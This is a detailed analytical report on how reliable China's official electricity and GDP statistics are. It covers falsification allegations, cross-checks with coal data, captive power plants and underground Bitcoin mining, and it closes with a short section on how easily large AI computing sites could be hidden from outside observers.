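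Fernald and his colleagues found GDP more informative after 2008, when Chen and colleagues thought it had become more inflated. Both can be right, because a growth figure that is always about two points too high can still rise and fall at the right times. But Chen and colleagues do conflict with Clark and colleagues, who estimated growth above the official rate for a period in which Chen and colleagues estimated it below. The tax records are probably the better guide to the level of growth, because a firm has little reason to pay tax on sales it did not make, and because Clark and colleagues took their level from official GDP.

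Other economists defend the official figures as generally accurate, and Clark and colleagues count Carsten Holz among them. Holz's own tests found few statistical anomalies in the GDP data, and they have the advantage of not relying on electricity. But they are designed to detect invented numbers, and would miss a price index that was slightly wrong every year or the modest exaggeration that Chen and colleagues describe.

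### What the comparison assumes about electricity

All these comparisons have the same logical structure. The difference between reported growth in electricity use and reported growth in GDP has three possible sources: a real change in electricity use per unit of output, an error in the electricity figure and an error in the GDP figure. In 2015 the difference was 0.5 − 6.9 = −6.4 points. The official data give this one number, and many combinations of the three sources add up to it. The table shows some hypothetical ones:

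| 2015, % or percentage points | Both figures right | GDP overstated | Electricity understated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True GDP growth | 6.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| True electricity growth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Real difference | −6.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Error in reported GDP growth | 0 | +3.4 | 0 |
| Error in reported electricity growth | 0 | 0 | −3.4 |
| **Reported difference** | **−6.4** | **−6.4** | **−6.4** |

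Users of the Li Keqiang index use electricity data to check GDP because they already believe the electricity data are better. There are decent grounds for this belief, such as metering and the match with foreign trade data, but none of them comes from the index. Using the index as proof that China's electricity figures are reliable would therefore be circular.

The index is also too coarse to reveal a large omission from the electricity data. If someone had removed 1% of national electricity use (about 12 GW on average) from the official total for the first time in 2025, reported growth in electricity use would have been 4.0% instead of 5.0%, and the index would have been 4.5% instead of 4.9%. The change would not have looked odd, because the index and GDP have differed by several points for reasons other than manipulation. If the same 1% had been missing in both 2024 and 2025, the growth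 rate would not have changed.

An indicator also becomes less trustworthy once people know others are watching it. Wallace's argument relied on electricity figures attracting little attention, which is also largely why Li could use them quietly in 2007. But NBS was already checking provincial GDP against electricity use, and after 2010 foreign investors could follow the index on a Bloomberg terminal. This gave officials who overstated GDP a reason to overstate electricity use too, or at least to hide a fall in it. In 2012, power-industry executives alleged that officials had pressured power plants to do so.

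## Whether the electricity figures themselves have been falsified

In June 2012, executives in China's power industry told the New York Times that local and provincial officials were making power-plant managers hide the extent of an economic slowdown. These insiders described how the falsification worked, whereas most complaints about Chinese statistics start from numbers that look odd.

### The allegations of June 2012

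*China's Economy Down More Than We Thought* (The Fiscal Times, 2012) cites a chief executive in the power sector who said that officials told managers to report zero change when electricity use fell. Another executive had access to grid data for Shandong and Jiangsu, two heavily industrial provinces. In the Taipei Times' version of the report, this executive said that electricity use in both had dropped by more than 10% in May from a year earlier. An economist with ties to NBS said that cities and provinces across the country were meanwhile reporting flat or slightly rising use, and that officials had begun to question whether some of the figures were genuine.

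The executives and the economist all spoke anonymously. The physical evidence was a record 9.5 million tonnes of coal at the port of Qinhuangdao, which suggested that power stations were burning less. Officials at every level also had a motive, because they were hoping for promotion as the country prepared to change its leaders. NBS denied that anyone had overstated the data.

Even if the executive was right about Shandong and Jiangsu, the effect on the national total would have been modest. The two provinces used roughly a sixth of China's electricity. If both reported no change when use had fallen by 10%, they would have added about 6.4 TWh to the national figure for May. National growth would then have been 3.5% instead of the official 5.2%. That difference of 1.7 percentage points is in line with the executives' and economists' rough estimate that false reporting was inflating various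 indicators by 1 or 2 points.

The executives accused officials of altering reports, and nobody claimed that they had altered meters. The claim about Shandong and Jiangsu depends on the grid's internal data being right. It is less clear how false reports from power plants would have got into the published figures for electricity use. Suppose a province's plants send out 90 units, the lines lose 6% and customers' meters record 84.6. If the plants report 100 units, the apparent losses rise to more than 15%. Somebody would have to alter the grid company's figures as well, or ignore the discrepancy.

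### Incentives and direct reporting

Cai (2012) reported in the South China Morning Post that economists at the big investment banks spent the following week answering worried clients. Lu Ting of Bank of America Merrill Lynch accepted that some local officials might exaggerate GDP and investment, but thought they had little reason to exaggerate energy use because Beijing also judged them on energy-saving targets. Zhu Haibin of JPMorgan Chase called the claim unfounded, arguing that a few large companies dominate power generation and send their figures straight to the central government through an automated system.

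Lu's argument is convincing against large exaggerations but less so against the kind the executives described. If a province reports 8% GDP growth and no change in electricity use, its electricity use per unit of GDP falls by 7%. Officials could therefore hide a fall in electricity use and still appear to be saving energy.

Zhu's automated system stops local officials from changing a figure after a company submits it, but they can still pressure the company beforehand. Lelyveld (2012) reported in *China Data Fraud Spreads* that by April, soon after NBS had moved to direct reporting, NBS head Ma Jiantang was complaining that officials had ordered companies to submit inflated production and profit figures. The power executives described a very similar practice two months later, though Ma was not talking about power plants in particular.

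Derek Scissors of the Heritage Foundation went further than the executives, telling Lelyveld that the electricity figures had "been falsified for a long time". He said that national statisticians smooth out growth and would adjust the electricity figures whenever somebody noticed that they didn't match GDP. Later data count against this, because statisticians who were doing so would hardly have published growth in electricity use that was far below GDP growth in 2015 and above it in 2024.

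### What the official figures for 2012 showed

The National Energy Administration (NEA) did report a slowdown in 2012. Growth in electricity use fell to 3.7% in April, the lowest rate in 16 months, before recovering to 5.2% in May. The table below uses NEA figures from three notes by the Japan Electric Power Information Center (JEPIC): *中国：4月の消費電力量伸び率は16カ月以来最少*, *中国：5月の消費電力量の伸び幅拡大* (2012) and *中国：7月の消費電力量は前年比4.5％増* (2012). Running hours are a plant's output divided by its capacity. The last column and the running hours for May are approximate because they come from subtracting one cumulative figure from the next.

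| Change on a year earlier, 2012 | January–April | May | June–July |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity use | +6.0% | +5.2% | +4.5% |
| Running hours, thermal plants | −2% | −10% | −10% |
| Running hours, hydropower | −9% | +24% | +21% |

The NEA published data showing that thermal plants, most of which burn coal, ran about 10% less in May than a year earlier. This was partly because rivers had recovered after a dry start to the year, so dams produced more. The 12 GW of new thermal plants that opened in the first five months also spread generation over more capacity. For these reasons, coal would have piled up at Qinhuangdao even if total demand had kept growing.

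The coal had other possible explanations. Scissors thought it was left over from a downturn in late 2011, and Lelyveld suggested that illegal mines might have been producing more than the economy could use. NBS had stopped publishing monthly coal figures, which made it harder to choose between these explanations.

The figures by sector also make nationwide falsification less likely. Services and households accounted for about half of the increase in electricity use from January to May, although they used only a quarter of the electricity. An official who wanted to hide a slump in factories would more likely have inflated industrial use, which officially grew by only 3.8%. None of this rules out false reports from Shandong, Jiangsu or individual plants elsewhere.

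Later studies give the allegation little support, but few of them tested it. In *China's Slowdown May Be Worse Than Official Data Suggest*, published in August 2012, Koech and Wang (2012) concluded from industrial electricity use that China may have overstated industrial production that year. Their employer, the Dallas Fed (2012), one of America's regional central banks, suggested in a press release that the aim may have been to mask the economy's weakness. Koech and Wang used the electricity figures as their yardstick, so they could not also show that those figures were accurate. If officials had inflated them, the real slowdown was worse than Koech and Wang thought.

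The foreign trade figures that Fernald and colleagues used are better evidence, and they show no sign that China understated its slowdown in 2012. If officials had hidden a severe slump by falsifying both GDP and electricity figures, the slump should have shown up in trade. But their method probably could not have detected an overstatement of one or two percentage points in electricity growth.

Electricity growth fell well behind GDP growth two years later. David Fridley, the energy analyst who had studied the coal revision, calculated that electricity use rose by an average of 1.09% for each 1% of GDP growth from 2005 to 2013, but by only 0.51% in 2014. He told Radio Free Asia (*Statistical Flaws May Inflate China's GDP*) that he took this as a sign of overstated GDP rather than falsified energy data. If officials had routinely inflated the electricity figures to match GDP, the two growth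 rates should not have diverged so sharply.

Some of the weak growth in 2014 could also have come from officials giving up earlier exaggerations. A province that reports 100 units when it used 90 has to keep exaggerating, or its growth will look poor when it returns to honest reporting. That correction would look the same as a real slowdown in the national figures.

### NBS, the CEC and databases that copy them

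A more general test is to compare electricity figures from different organisations. NBS and the China Electricity Council (CEC) publish different totals for generation, partly because they count different plants. The CEC's data cover all generation connected to the grid, whereas the monthly NBS data cover only plants above a certain size (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2021, *Unprecedented decarbonization of China's power system in the post-COVID era*). The monthly NBS figures therefore leave out distributed solar power, such as rooftop panels, which made up nearly half of China's solar capacity.

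This difference can affect growth rates as well as totals. Suppose a country generates 1,000 TWh one year, including 20 from rooftop solar, and 1,050 TWh the next, including 40 from rooftop solar. The full count grows by 5%, while a count of large plants grows by 3.1%, from 980 to 1,010 TWh. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them widens as people install more panels.

Annual totals for electricity supply and use can be compared approximately for 2012. The International Energy Agency put generation at 4,994 TWh and supply within China, after trade with its neighbours, at 4,983 TWh. ChinaFile notes that NBS supplied the energy balances that the agency used for its 2015 revision, and the earlier edition with these figures was probably based on NBS data too. The NEA put electricity use that year at 4,960 TWh, a figure that probably came from the industry's own returns. The difference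 between supply and use is 23 TWh, or 0.5%.

The agency also gives a figure of 4,128 TWh for final consumption in 2012, 17% below the NEA's 4,960. The gap comes from different definitions, not falsification. Final consumption leaves out line losses and the electricity that power stations and other energy producers use themselves, while the NEA's total is so close to total supply that it must include most of this.

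Zhu and colleagues compared their own data, which they had built from CEC and NBS figures, with other widely used databases, including those of the International Energy Agency and BP. They found the following uncertainties, which came mainly from differences between the databases:

| Source of electricity | Uncertainty |
|---|---:|
| All sources | ±1.1% |
| Coal | ±0.7% |
| All low-carbon sources | ±4.5% |
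| Oil | ±24.4% |
| Biomass, geothermal and other renewables | ±27.7% |

A spread of 1.1% is small, though at the 2025 level of electricity use it equals an average of 13 GW. The databases' close agreement on coal power is mildly reassuring, because it shows that they have not made large mistakes in copying or classifying the figures.

The figures from the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), the China Electricity Council (CEC) and foreign databases differ by only about 1%, but this isn't independent confirmation, because nearly all the data come from the same Chinese power companies. If plants in one province overstated their output by 10%, NBS and the CEC could both record the false figure, and foreign databases would copy it. All of them would be wrong by the same amount, and the gap between them would still be about 1%.

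Estimates of China's emissions often have the same problem. In *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019–2025*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculate each province's monthly power station emissions by scaling a baseline to the thermal generation that NBS reports. They also have daily figures for coal use at major power plants in 25 provinces, which could in principle provide a check, but they use these only to divide each month's total among its days. An error in the NBS total would therefore carry over into their estimate.

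### Electricity in the census revisions

The economic censuses offered another chance to find errors in the electricity totals. After the second census, NBS raised its coal figures but left total final electricity use unchanged. The evidence from the third census is less direct, but the correction to coal was much smaller for power stations than for industry, which suggests that NBS had not missed much coal-fired generation.

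The increase in non-fossil energy after the third census doesn't necessarily mean that NBS had found more electricity. To add hydropower to coal, statisticians can count it as the amount of coal a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. If they change the amount of coal they assume per kilowatt-hour, the energy total changes even when the amount of electricity stays the same.

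A census might raise recorded coal use but not recorded electricity use, because a new workshop missing from the official list of businesses can buy coal without anyone recording where it went, but still needs an electricity account. The grid company therefore counts the workshop's power from the first month, and when enumerators eventually find it, NBS only has to add its coal.

That explanation applies only to electricity that passes through a grid company's meter, not to power that a factory generates for itself. The unchanged totals are fair evidence that the grid was already counting small customers, but they are poor evidence that every large plant was reporting honestly, because enumerators were not auditing power companies.

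### Coal burned and electricity produced

Generating a unit of electricity takes a roughly predictable amount of coal, so reported output can be checked against reported coal use. Gosens, Turnbull and Jotzo (2021) made this comparison in *An installation-level model of China's coal sector*, which models how coal moves through the country. They divided coal-fired output by the average efficiency of China's coal plants to estimate how much coal the plants should have burned, then compared the estimate with the reported figure for coal used in power generation. The output and coal-use figures both came from SXcoal, a Chinese data company that relies on official statistics.

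| | Coal-fired output (TWh) | Average efficiency | Coal implied by output (million tce) | Coal reported for power (million tce) | Excess of implied coal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 3,849 | 34.6% | 1,368 | 1,179 | 16.1% |
| 2016 | 4,029 | 34.9% | 1,416 | 1,221 | 16.0% |
| 2017 | 4,215 | 35.2% | 1,470 | 1,262 | 16.5% |
| 2018 | 4,547 | 35.5% | 1,574 | 1,349 | 16.7% |
| 2019 | 4,694 | 35.7% | 1,615 | 1,381 | 17.0% |
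| 2020 | 4,765 | 36.0% | 1,627 | 1,399 | 16.3% |

Gosens and colleagues describe the difference as roughly 15%, though their figures give 16 to 17% of the coal reported. In every year, the plants seem to have produced more electricity than the recorded coal could have generated. Unreported generation would have the opposite effect, making the recorded coal too high for the recorded output, unless someone had hidden the coal as well.

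The mismatch could mean that power companies overstate their output, but the overstatement would have to be very large. If the coal and efficiency figures for 2019 were right, real output was about 4,010 TWh rather than the reported 4,694 TWh. Companies would have invented some 680 TWh, an average of 78 GW, and either customers' bills or line losses would have to account for it.

Gosens and colleagues think the output figures probably include captive power plants, whose coal the statistics list under other industries. They corrected for this by moving the missing coal out of the "others" category. This correction is plausible, but it removes 91% of the category's coal for 2019, leaving very little for its other users. Some of the captive plants' coal may have been counted under chemicals or building materials instead.

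The efficiency figures may also be too low. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, estimated them for individual plants. If the average plant was 38% efficient in 2019 rather than 35.7%, the mismatch would shrink from 17% to 10%, and at 41.8% it would disappear. Another weakness is that the conversion of SXcoal's coal figures to energy uses the same heat content, 4,700 kilocalories per kilogram, for all power-station coal in all six years.

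Another part of the mismatch may come from the output figure. Gosens and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Ember that coal power plants generated 4,631 TWh in 2020. This is 3% below their own figure, which they calculated by subtracting estimates for gas, biomass and other fuels from SXcoal's data. With Ember's estimate, the mismatch for 2020 is 13%.

The mismatch stayed within a range of one percentage point for six years. This steadiness is more informative than the mismatch's size because it suggests a persistent difference in classification or conversion. If power companies had overstated coal-fired output by 3% in one bad year and reported their coal use honestly, the mismatch would have jumped from about 16% to more than 19%. It did not jump in 2015, when electricity use barely grew and officials might have been most tempted to inflate the figures.

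The check would miss an exaggeration that stayed the same every year, or one in which managers inflated coal and output together. It also starts in 2015, three years after the alleged falsification. It is still useful evidence against large, sudden distortions of the national figures for coal power.

### What companies falsified when inspectors caught them

Chinese power companies have falsified some data. The national carbon market, which began trading in July 2021 with power generation as its only sector, gives each plant emissions allowances for every unit of electricity it produces. A plant that emits more than its allowances cover has to buy more, so it gains by making its coal appear to contain less carbon or its output appear larger.

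Suppose a plant generates 5 TWh and receives allowances of 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 4.25 million tonnes in total. If it emits 4.40 million tonnes, it must buy allowances for the other 150,000 tonnes. It could remove the shortfall by understating the carbon in its coal by 4%, which would lower its reported emissions to 4.22 million tonnes, or by overstating its electricity output by 4%, which would raise its allowances to 4.42 million tonnes.

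The published cases mostly concern coal samples and related paperwork. In July 2021, reports showed that a consultancy had falsified emissions data for companies in the market, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. The environment ministry then sent 31 inspection teams between October and December, and in March 2022 it named four firms that had tested coal or checked emissions reports.

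*Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) reported the ministry's finding that the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou knew some companies had kept no coal samples for 2019 and 2020 and suggested that they supply fake ones. The ministry also said that when other companies handed over their samples in batches, Zhongtan Nengtou altered the dates and issued reports as though it had tested the coal every month. According to the ministry, a laboratory in Liaoning also issued monthly reports without receiving monthly samples.

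The other two firms were supposed to verify emissions reports. The ministry said that staff who signed reports for SinoCarbon had taken no part in the checks, and that the firm had ignored falsified test reports. Employees of Qingdao Xinuo walked around the sites, took some photographs and claimed to have inspected coal-testing records that did not exist. Reuters corrected *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022) to make clear that not every accusation applied to every firm. S&P Global (2022) described cases ranging from incompetence to fraud.

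None of these accounts mentions altered electricity output, although overstating it would have helped the plants just as much. The plants probably did not overstate it because the grid company that buys the electricity keeps its own record of how much it received. A coal sample, by contrast, passes only between the plant and a laboratory it pays. This is some of the best evidence that metering makes electricity figures harder to falsify, because it shows what companies did when they had a reason to cheat.

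The evidence is limited, partly because the four firms tested coal or verified reports, so inspectors looking into them would naturally find false tests and careless verification. The inspection teams did look at how plants monitored production, according to Climate Cooperation China, but an auditor looking for altered meters would have started elsewhere. Penalties also varied so much between provinces that the published cases are a poor guide to how common cheating was. Shanxi punished four of its 63 companies, and Anhui punished one of 69, with a fine of 20,000 yuan.

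The market gives the government a record of fuel and output that it collects separately from NBS. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* states that power companies had to report if they had emitted at least 26,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 or 2021. The same threshold applied to captive plants. Inspectors could compare these returns with those the same plants file with statistical offices. Matching figures would be only modest evidence of honesty, since one manager might prepare both.

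Karplus, Shen and Zhang (2018), in *Herding Cats*, used statistical methods designed to detect manipulated data and found evidence that large industrial firms also deliberately exaggerated their energy savings between 2006 and 2010, under a national programme that set them energy-saving targets. The programme's high success rate in those years was therefore probably overstated. From 2011 to 2015, the number of firms in the programme grew roughly tenfold and the share that met their targets fell, which Karplus and colleagues argue is consistent with less misreporting.

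This does not show that the firms altered their electricity meters. An energy saving is the difference between what a firm used and what it says it would otherwise have used, so a firm can exaggerate the saving by raising only the second number. If some firms did understate their energy use, this was easier to do with coal, which no grid company was measuring. These firms also wanted to appear to use less energy, whereas the officials in the executives' account of 2012 wanted to hide a fall.

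### How much confidence the totals deserve

No published case shows that a company altered the metered output of a power plant or the metered use of a large customer, but on its own this is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. The published cases of falsification come from investigations of coal samples and energy savings. The executives who complained about the electricity figures in 2012 did so anonymously, so a falsified return could easily have escaped notice.

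Better evidence comes from tests that might expose badly falsified figures. The electricity figures moved with other countries' trade data, and the ratio of coal to output hardly changed between 2015 and 2020. Those who cheated in the carbon market falsified coal data, although they could have gained as much by falsifying electricity data. These results make a large or sudden falsification of the national total unlikely, but the tests are much less useful for detecting a steady error or false reporting in a single province.

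It is reasonable to trust the annual totals for grid electricity to within a few percent, though this is a judgement, since no outsider has audited the meters. Growth figures for a single month deserve less trust, because the falsification alleged in 2012 could have added nearly two percentage points without any of these tests detecting it. The most direct way to settle that allegation would be to compare the grid companies' own readings for Shandong and Jiangsu in May 2012 with the figures the two provinces reported.

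## Electricity use outside the official record: captive plants and hidden Bitcoin mining

Metering works best as a safeguard when a grid company buys the electricity and a separate customer pays for it. A captive power plant, which a factory or other user owns and runs mainly for its own supply, can operate without a grid company or a separate customer. Some of China's captive plants ran for years without approval, and the electricity industry's statistics left out the largest group of captive plants until 2015. Bitcoin miners had to hide from the authorities after a national ban in 2021, but much of the power they used probably stayed in the official totals under another name.

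### Factories with their own power stations

China had 142 GW of coal-fired captive plants at the end of 2017, according to IHS Markit's *The End of Cheap Electricity* (2018). That was about the size of France's entire power fleet and 13% of China's thermal capacity. Captive plants made up 49% of coal-fired capacity in Xinjiang and 30% in Shandong. Both have large aluminium smelters, which need a large, steady supply of electricity.

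The CEC counts most of this power. Its table for 2015, translated in China Energy Portal's *2015 detailed electricity statistics*, shows roughly how much there is. China generated 5,740 TWh that year. Power stations used 292 TWh of it (about 5%) themselves, and grid companies supplied 4,857 TWh. The remaining 591 TWh, an average of 67 GW and about a tenth of national use, must have reached users some other way. Small local grids may have carried part of it, but most was probably captive generation. As a check, 142 GW of plants running for 4,364 hours, the average for thermal plants in 2015, would produce 620 TWh.

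The figures for captive plants depend heavily on what their owners report. If a plant's electricity never enters the public grid, a false report doesn't affect the grid's line losses, and no grid company has its own readings to check the report against. Omissions in the China Electricity Council's data can also carry over into the National Bureau of Statistics' yearbook, which takes two of its energy chapter's tables from the Council, according to the chapter's *Brief Introduction*.

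### Weiqiao's missing electricity

The best-documented case is Shandong Weiqiao Pioneering Group, a textile company that became the world's largest aluminium producer. Slater reports in *Coal power and privilege* that in 2017 the company had about 14.4 GW of coal plants in Binzhou, a prefecture in Shandong, and ran them at roughly 80% of capacity, while the province's thermal plants averaged 59%. It also sold surplus power to the public. After a dispute in 2009, local officials helped it replace State Grid, the national grid company, as the area's main supplier, and residents of Zouping county paid about half the average provincial price.

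In late 2015 it emerged that Weiqiao had illegally misreported both its coal and electricity use. The correction raised reported national electricity use in non-ferrous metals by 25% for 2015, although the sector's output grew by less than 7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the sector needed about 17% more electricity per unit of output than the year before, which is not credible.

A note under the CEC's 2015 table confirms that the industry's statistics formally included Weiqiao only from that year. The CEC also restated its figures for 2014 to match. The first totals for the two years appear in China Energy Portal's *2014 electricity statistics* and in a report by Caruana, a trade journalist, so it is possible to compare them with the restated ones:

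| Electricity use, TWh | 2014 | 2015 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First published | 5,523 | 5,550 | 0.5% |
| Restated, with Weiqiao | 5,639 | 5,693 | 0.96% |
| **Difference** | **116 (2.1%)** | **143 (2.6%)** | |

Weiqiao probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because early totals change as final returns come in. Its 14.4 GW of plants, running at 80% of capacity, would generate only about 101 TWh a year, and it had fewer plants in 2014.

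The CEC table also allows a narrower estimate. It lists generation of 5,372 TWh in 2013 and 5,680 TWh in 2014, a rise of 5.7%. It also shows power supply growing 0.58 times as fast as GDP in 2014. GDP grew 7.3%, which implies that supply rose only 4.2%, to about 5,600 TWh. The most likely explanation is that the CEC calculated the growth ratio before it added Weiqiao. If so, the company accounted for about 80 TWh in 2014, an average of 9 GW and 1.4% of national electricity use.

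The omission affected growth rates as well as totals. With Weiqiao included in both years, electricity use grew by almost 1% in 2015 instead of 0.5%, which would raise the Li Keqiang index for that year from 3.2% to 3.4%. Official growth in earlier years was probably also too low. All the plants Weiqiao had in 2017 dated from after 2010. If its unrecorded use rose from almost nothing to 80 TWh in four years, the official data missed about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. The published series still has a break between 2013 and 2014 because the CEC adjusted only the 2014 figure.

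It is less clear how much of this was deception. Weiqiao misreported its figures, but the CEC also collects its data from grid and generating companies, and Weiqiao, an aluminium producer that supplied its own electricity, was neither. The CEC almost certainly knew about a company that supplied electricity to a whole district. Nothing in Slater's account suggests that Weiqiao altered its meters, and it could have reported less than they showed.

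Slater thought new carbon-reporting rules might have exposed the discrepancy. Large emitters had to start reporting emissions in 2015, and a company whose emissions were far too high for its stated electricity use would have attracted questions. Officials could also have compared stated electricity use with aluminium output, since smelting a tonne takes roughly 13,500 kilowatt-hours.

In early 2017, a short-seller alleged that Weiqiao's listed subsidiary had hidden 21.6 billion yuan of costs, especially for electricity from its parent. The short-seller stood to profit if the subsidiary's share price fell, and the company's supporters blamed American interests. But the episode shows that unusual power use can appear in company accounts as well as in energy statistics.

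### Coal units without approval

In 2016 the county's environmental office told Weiqiao to stop building a 4.8 GW power plant and to shut a 1.3 GW one because the company had not obtained environmental approval, which is a separate problem from the statistics. The office also ordered several aluminium production lines to stop, but production apparently continued.

Higher levels of government became stricter in 2017. In July, Shandong province declared 2.68 million tonnes of Weiqiao's annual aluminium capacity illegal and ordered the closure of 5.7 GW of illegal coal units, apparently also Weiqiao's. It told Xinfa, another aluminium producer with 11.2 GW of power plants, to close 1 GW. In December the environment ministry released the results of a central inspection. According to Yicai Global's *China environment ministry names and shames local governments*, inspectors found that Weiqiao had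 illegally built 45 generating units since 2013 and that the local government had never taken effective measures to stop it.

Local officials could not have overlooked 45 generating units, but they had reasons to leave them alone. Weiqiao's aluminium business employed about 160,000 people in Binzhou and supported another 100,000 jobs. The missing record in this case was an approval, and a company could still correctly report the coal use and output of an unapproved unit. Weiqiao had neither obtained approval nor reported those figures correctly, whereas the published findings about Xinfa concern only approval.

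Less evidence has been published about Xinjiang, even though nearly half its coal capacity was captive. SMM's *Chinese Authorities to Examine Captive Power Plants at Aluminum Smelters* reported plans to inspect at least three producers in each of six provinces, including Xinjiang and Shandong. Inspectors were to count the plants and check whether they complied with the rules, paid the required fees and met emission standards. The listed checks did not include comparing the electricity the plants had generated with what they had reported, so passing the inspection would have been little evidence that their statistics were accurate.

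The central government's control of new coal plants was also weak. In early 2021, its environmental inspectors publicly criticised the NEA, the source of the monthly electricity totals, for failing to limit coal plant expansion, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2021) describes.

### Bitcoin mining after the ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess numbers until one meets the network's rules and earns new bitcoins. The network's computing power, or hashrate, is the total number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly miners find valid numbers, but that rate doesn't show where the machines are.

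The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of world Bitcoin hashrate at more than 65% in April 2020 and 46% in April 2021, according to ForkLog. The government then banned mining, and world hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. Cambridge's estimate of China's share dropped to zero in July and August, jumped to 22.3% (30.5 EH/s) in September, and was 21.1% in January 2022.

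The figures come from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools gave the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance data on where their members seemed to be connecting from. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledges that miners can disguise their location. Its map showed 3.1% of world mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

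They also thought it unlikely that miners could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in China within a month. They found it more plausible that many had never stopped, had made themselves appear to be abroad after the ban, and had become less cautious by September. Their own numbers support this. The American figures for August imply a world total of about 121 EH/s, and the Chinese figures for September imply about 137 EH/s. Hashrate outside China therefore seemed to fall from 121 to 106 EH/s in a month, although Kazakhstan, one of the largest mining countries, was still growing. Some of the machines counted abroad in August were probably already in China.

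The zero was the least reliable number in the series. Outsiders estimated it from data that miners could distort, and the ban had given miners a strong reason to do so.

### How much power the miners use

Converting hashrate to electricity use requires assuming how efficient the machines are. At one joule per trillion guesses, one EH/s takes one megawatt. The table uses an assumed 50 joules per trillion guesses for 2021 and 2022 and 25 for 2025 and 2026, and adds 10% for cooling and other equipment.

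| Date and source of estimate | China's share | EH/s | Average GW | TWh a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2021, Cambridge | 22.3% | 30.5 | 1.7 | 15 |
| January 2022, Cambridge | 21.1% | 39.6 | 2.2 | 19 |
| October 2025, Hashrate Index | 14.05% | 145 | 4.0 | 35 |
| November 2025, CryptoQuant | 15–20% | 155–206 | 4.3–5.7 | 37–50 |
| April 2026, Hashrate Index | 12% | 114 | 3.1 | 28 |

The October 2025 estimate appears in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), and Cryptonewz (2025) reports the range from the data provider CryptoQuant. The hashrates for that range are CryptoQuant's shares multiplied by Hashrate Index's world total. The April 2026 hashrate is 12% of the network total of 953 EH/s, with both figures taken from Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%*.

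Chinese mining used more electricity in 2025 than in 2022, even though China's share of world mining had fallen, because the Bitcoin network's total computing power had grown about fivefold. The power figures are uncertain by at least a third, partly because cheap electricity makes it worthwhile to keep old, inefficient machines running. If the machines used 35 joules per trillion hashes, the October 2025 estimate would be 5.6 GW instead of 4.0 GW.

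Hashrate Index estimated the Bitcoin network's hashrate at 941 EH/s for the end of September 2026, according to inbitcoinwetrust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power*. There is no newer figure for China, but if its share was still 12%, its miners were drawing about 3 GW.

These later estimates have some of the same weaknesses as the Cambridge series. Hashrate Index relies on data about internet addresses and fills gaps with assumptions. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* notes that miners can distort this data. Surveys of mining businesses, such as the one in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), are unlikely to do better because people running illegal mines have little reason to answer.

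Equipment sales also suggest that Bitcoin mining in China has rebounded. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned more than half its revenue in China in one recent quarter, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to HackerNoon's *China regains 14 percent of global bitcoin mining share in surprise revival*. Some buyers may have sent the machines abroad, so the sales don't show how large the rebound was.

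Chinese Bitcoin mining would equal 0.3% of national electricity use in 2025 if it used about 35 TWh. Most of that electricity was probably counted in the national total, because grid companies record the power they sell to miners under whatever business the account names. Power would be missing from the total only if miners took it without paying or bought it from a plant that did not report it. Cambridge mentions that some underground miners had access to off-grid electricity, but not how much they used.

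### An incomplete ban

Chinese officials looked for miners by checking for unusual electricity use and internet traffic and by asking the public for tips, as Inner Mongolia did when it opened a hotline in May 2021. Checks on electricity use can find a building that uses far more power than its stated business should need, but they depend on local officials and grid staff being willing to follow up.

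The estimates suggest that enforcement was far from complete, and by 2025 some miners made little effort to hide. One in Xinjiang, who gave only his surname, Wang, told Reuters that he had started the year before and that new projects were under construction. Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can send to other provinces, so using it locally is profitable. The National Development and Reform Commission, which issued the ban, did not answer questions from Reuters. The ban was still in force, but the authorities may have chosen to enforce it weakly, so the survival of mining is poor evidence of what they would miss if they looked hard.

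TheEnergyMag reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang in October 2025, and a similar story followed in December. *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China* (Burleson, 2025) describes claims that a crackdown had shut down 400,000 machines and cut hashrate by about 8%. The network soon recovered. Miners worldwide find about 144 valid blocks of transactions a day, and that number varies randomly by about 12, or 8%, from day to day. Chance alone could therefore explain a one-day fall of that size.

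### From mining to covert AI compute

The mining estimates show that several gigawatts of computing equipment can run in China without being listed separately in official statistics, even when the operators are defying government policy. For a covert state project, the government would order grid companies and statistical offices to conceal the equipment rather than look for it. Local officials gave Weiqiao similar help, but its misreporting ended when other parts of the state took an interest, whereas no higher authority could expose a project that the central government wanted to hide.

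Outsiders would also lose their main source of information. They could estimate Chinese mining because miners have to communicate with pools abroad and the network's total output is public. AI developers do not have to report to any such network, and AI training does not produce anything like aluminium, from whose tonnage outsiders can work out how much electricity a company must have used.

Other differences make AI harder to hide. Frances, in *Bitcoin News Today*, mentions mining sites of roughly 10 megawatts and a 245-megawatt AI campus in the United States. At those sizes, 4 GW would be spread across about 400 mining sites but only about 16 AI campuses. Miners can spread out because their machines hardly need to communicate, but developers have usually concentrated large training runs so that thousands of chips can exchange data quickly. Such sites need large substations and cooling systems,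 which are easier to spot than a shed full of mining machines. Running finished AI models is easier to hide than training them because companies can spread the work over many smaller sites.

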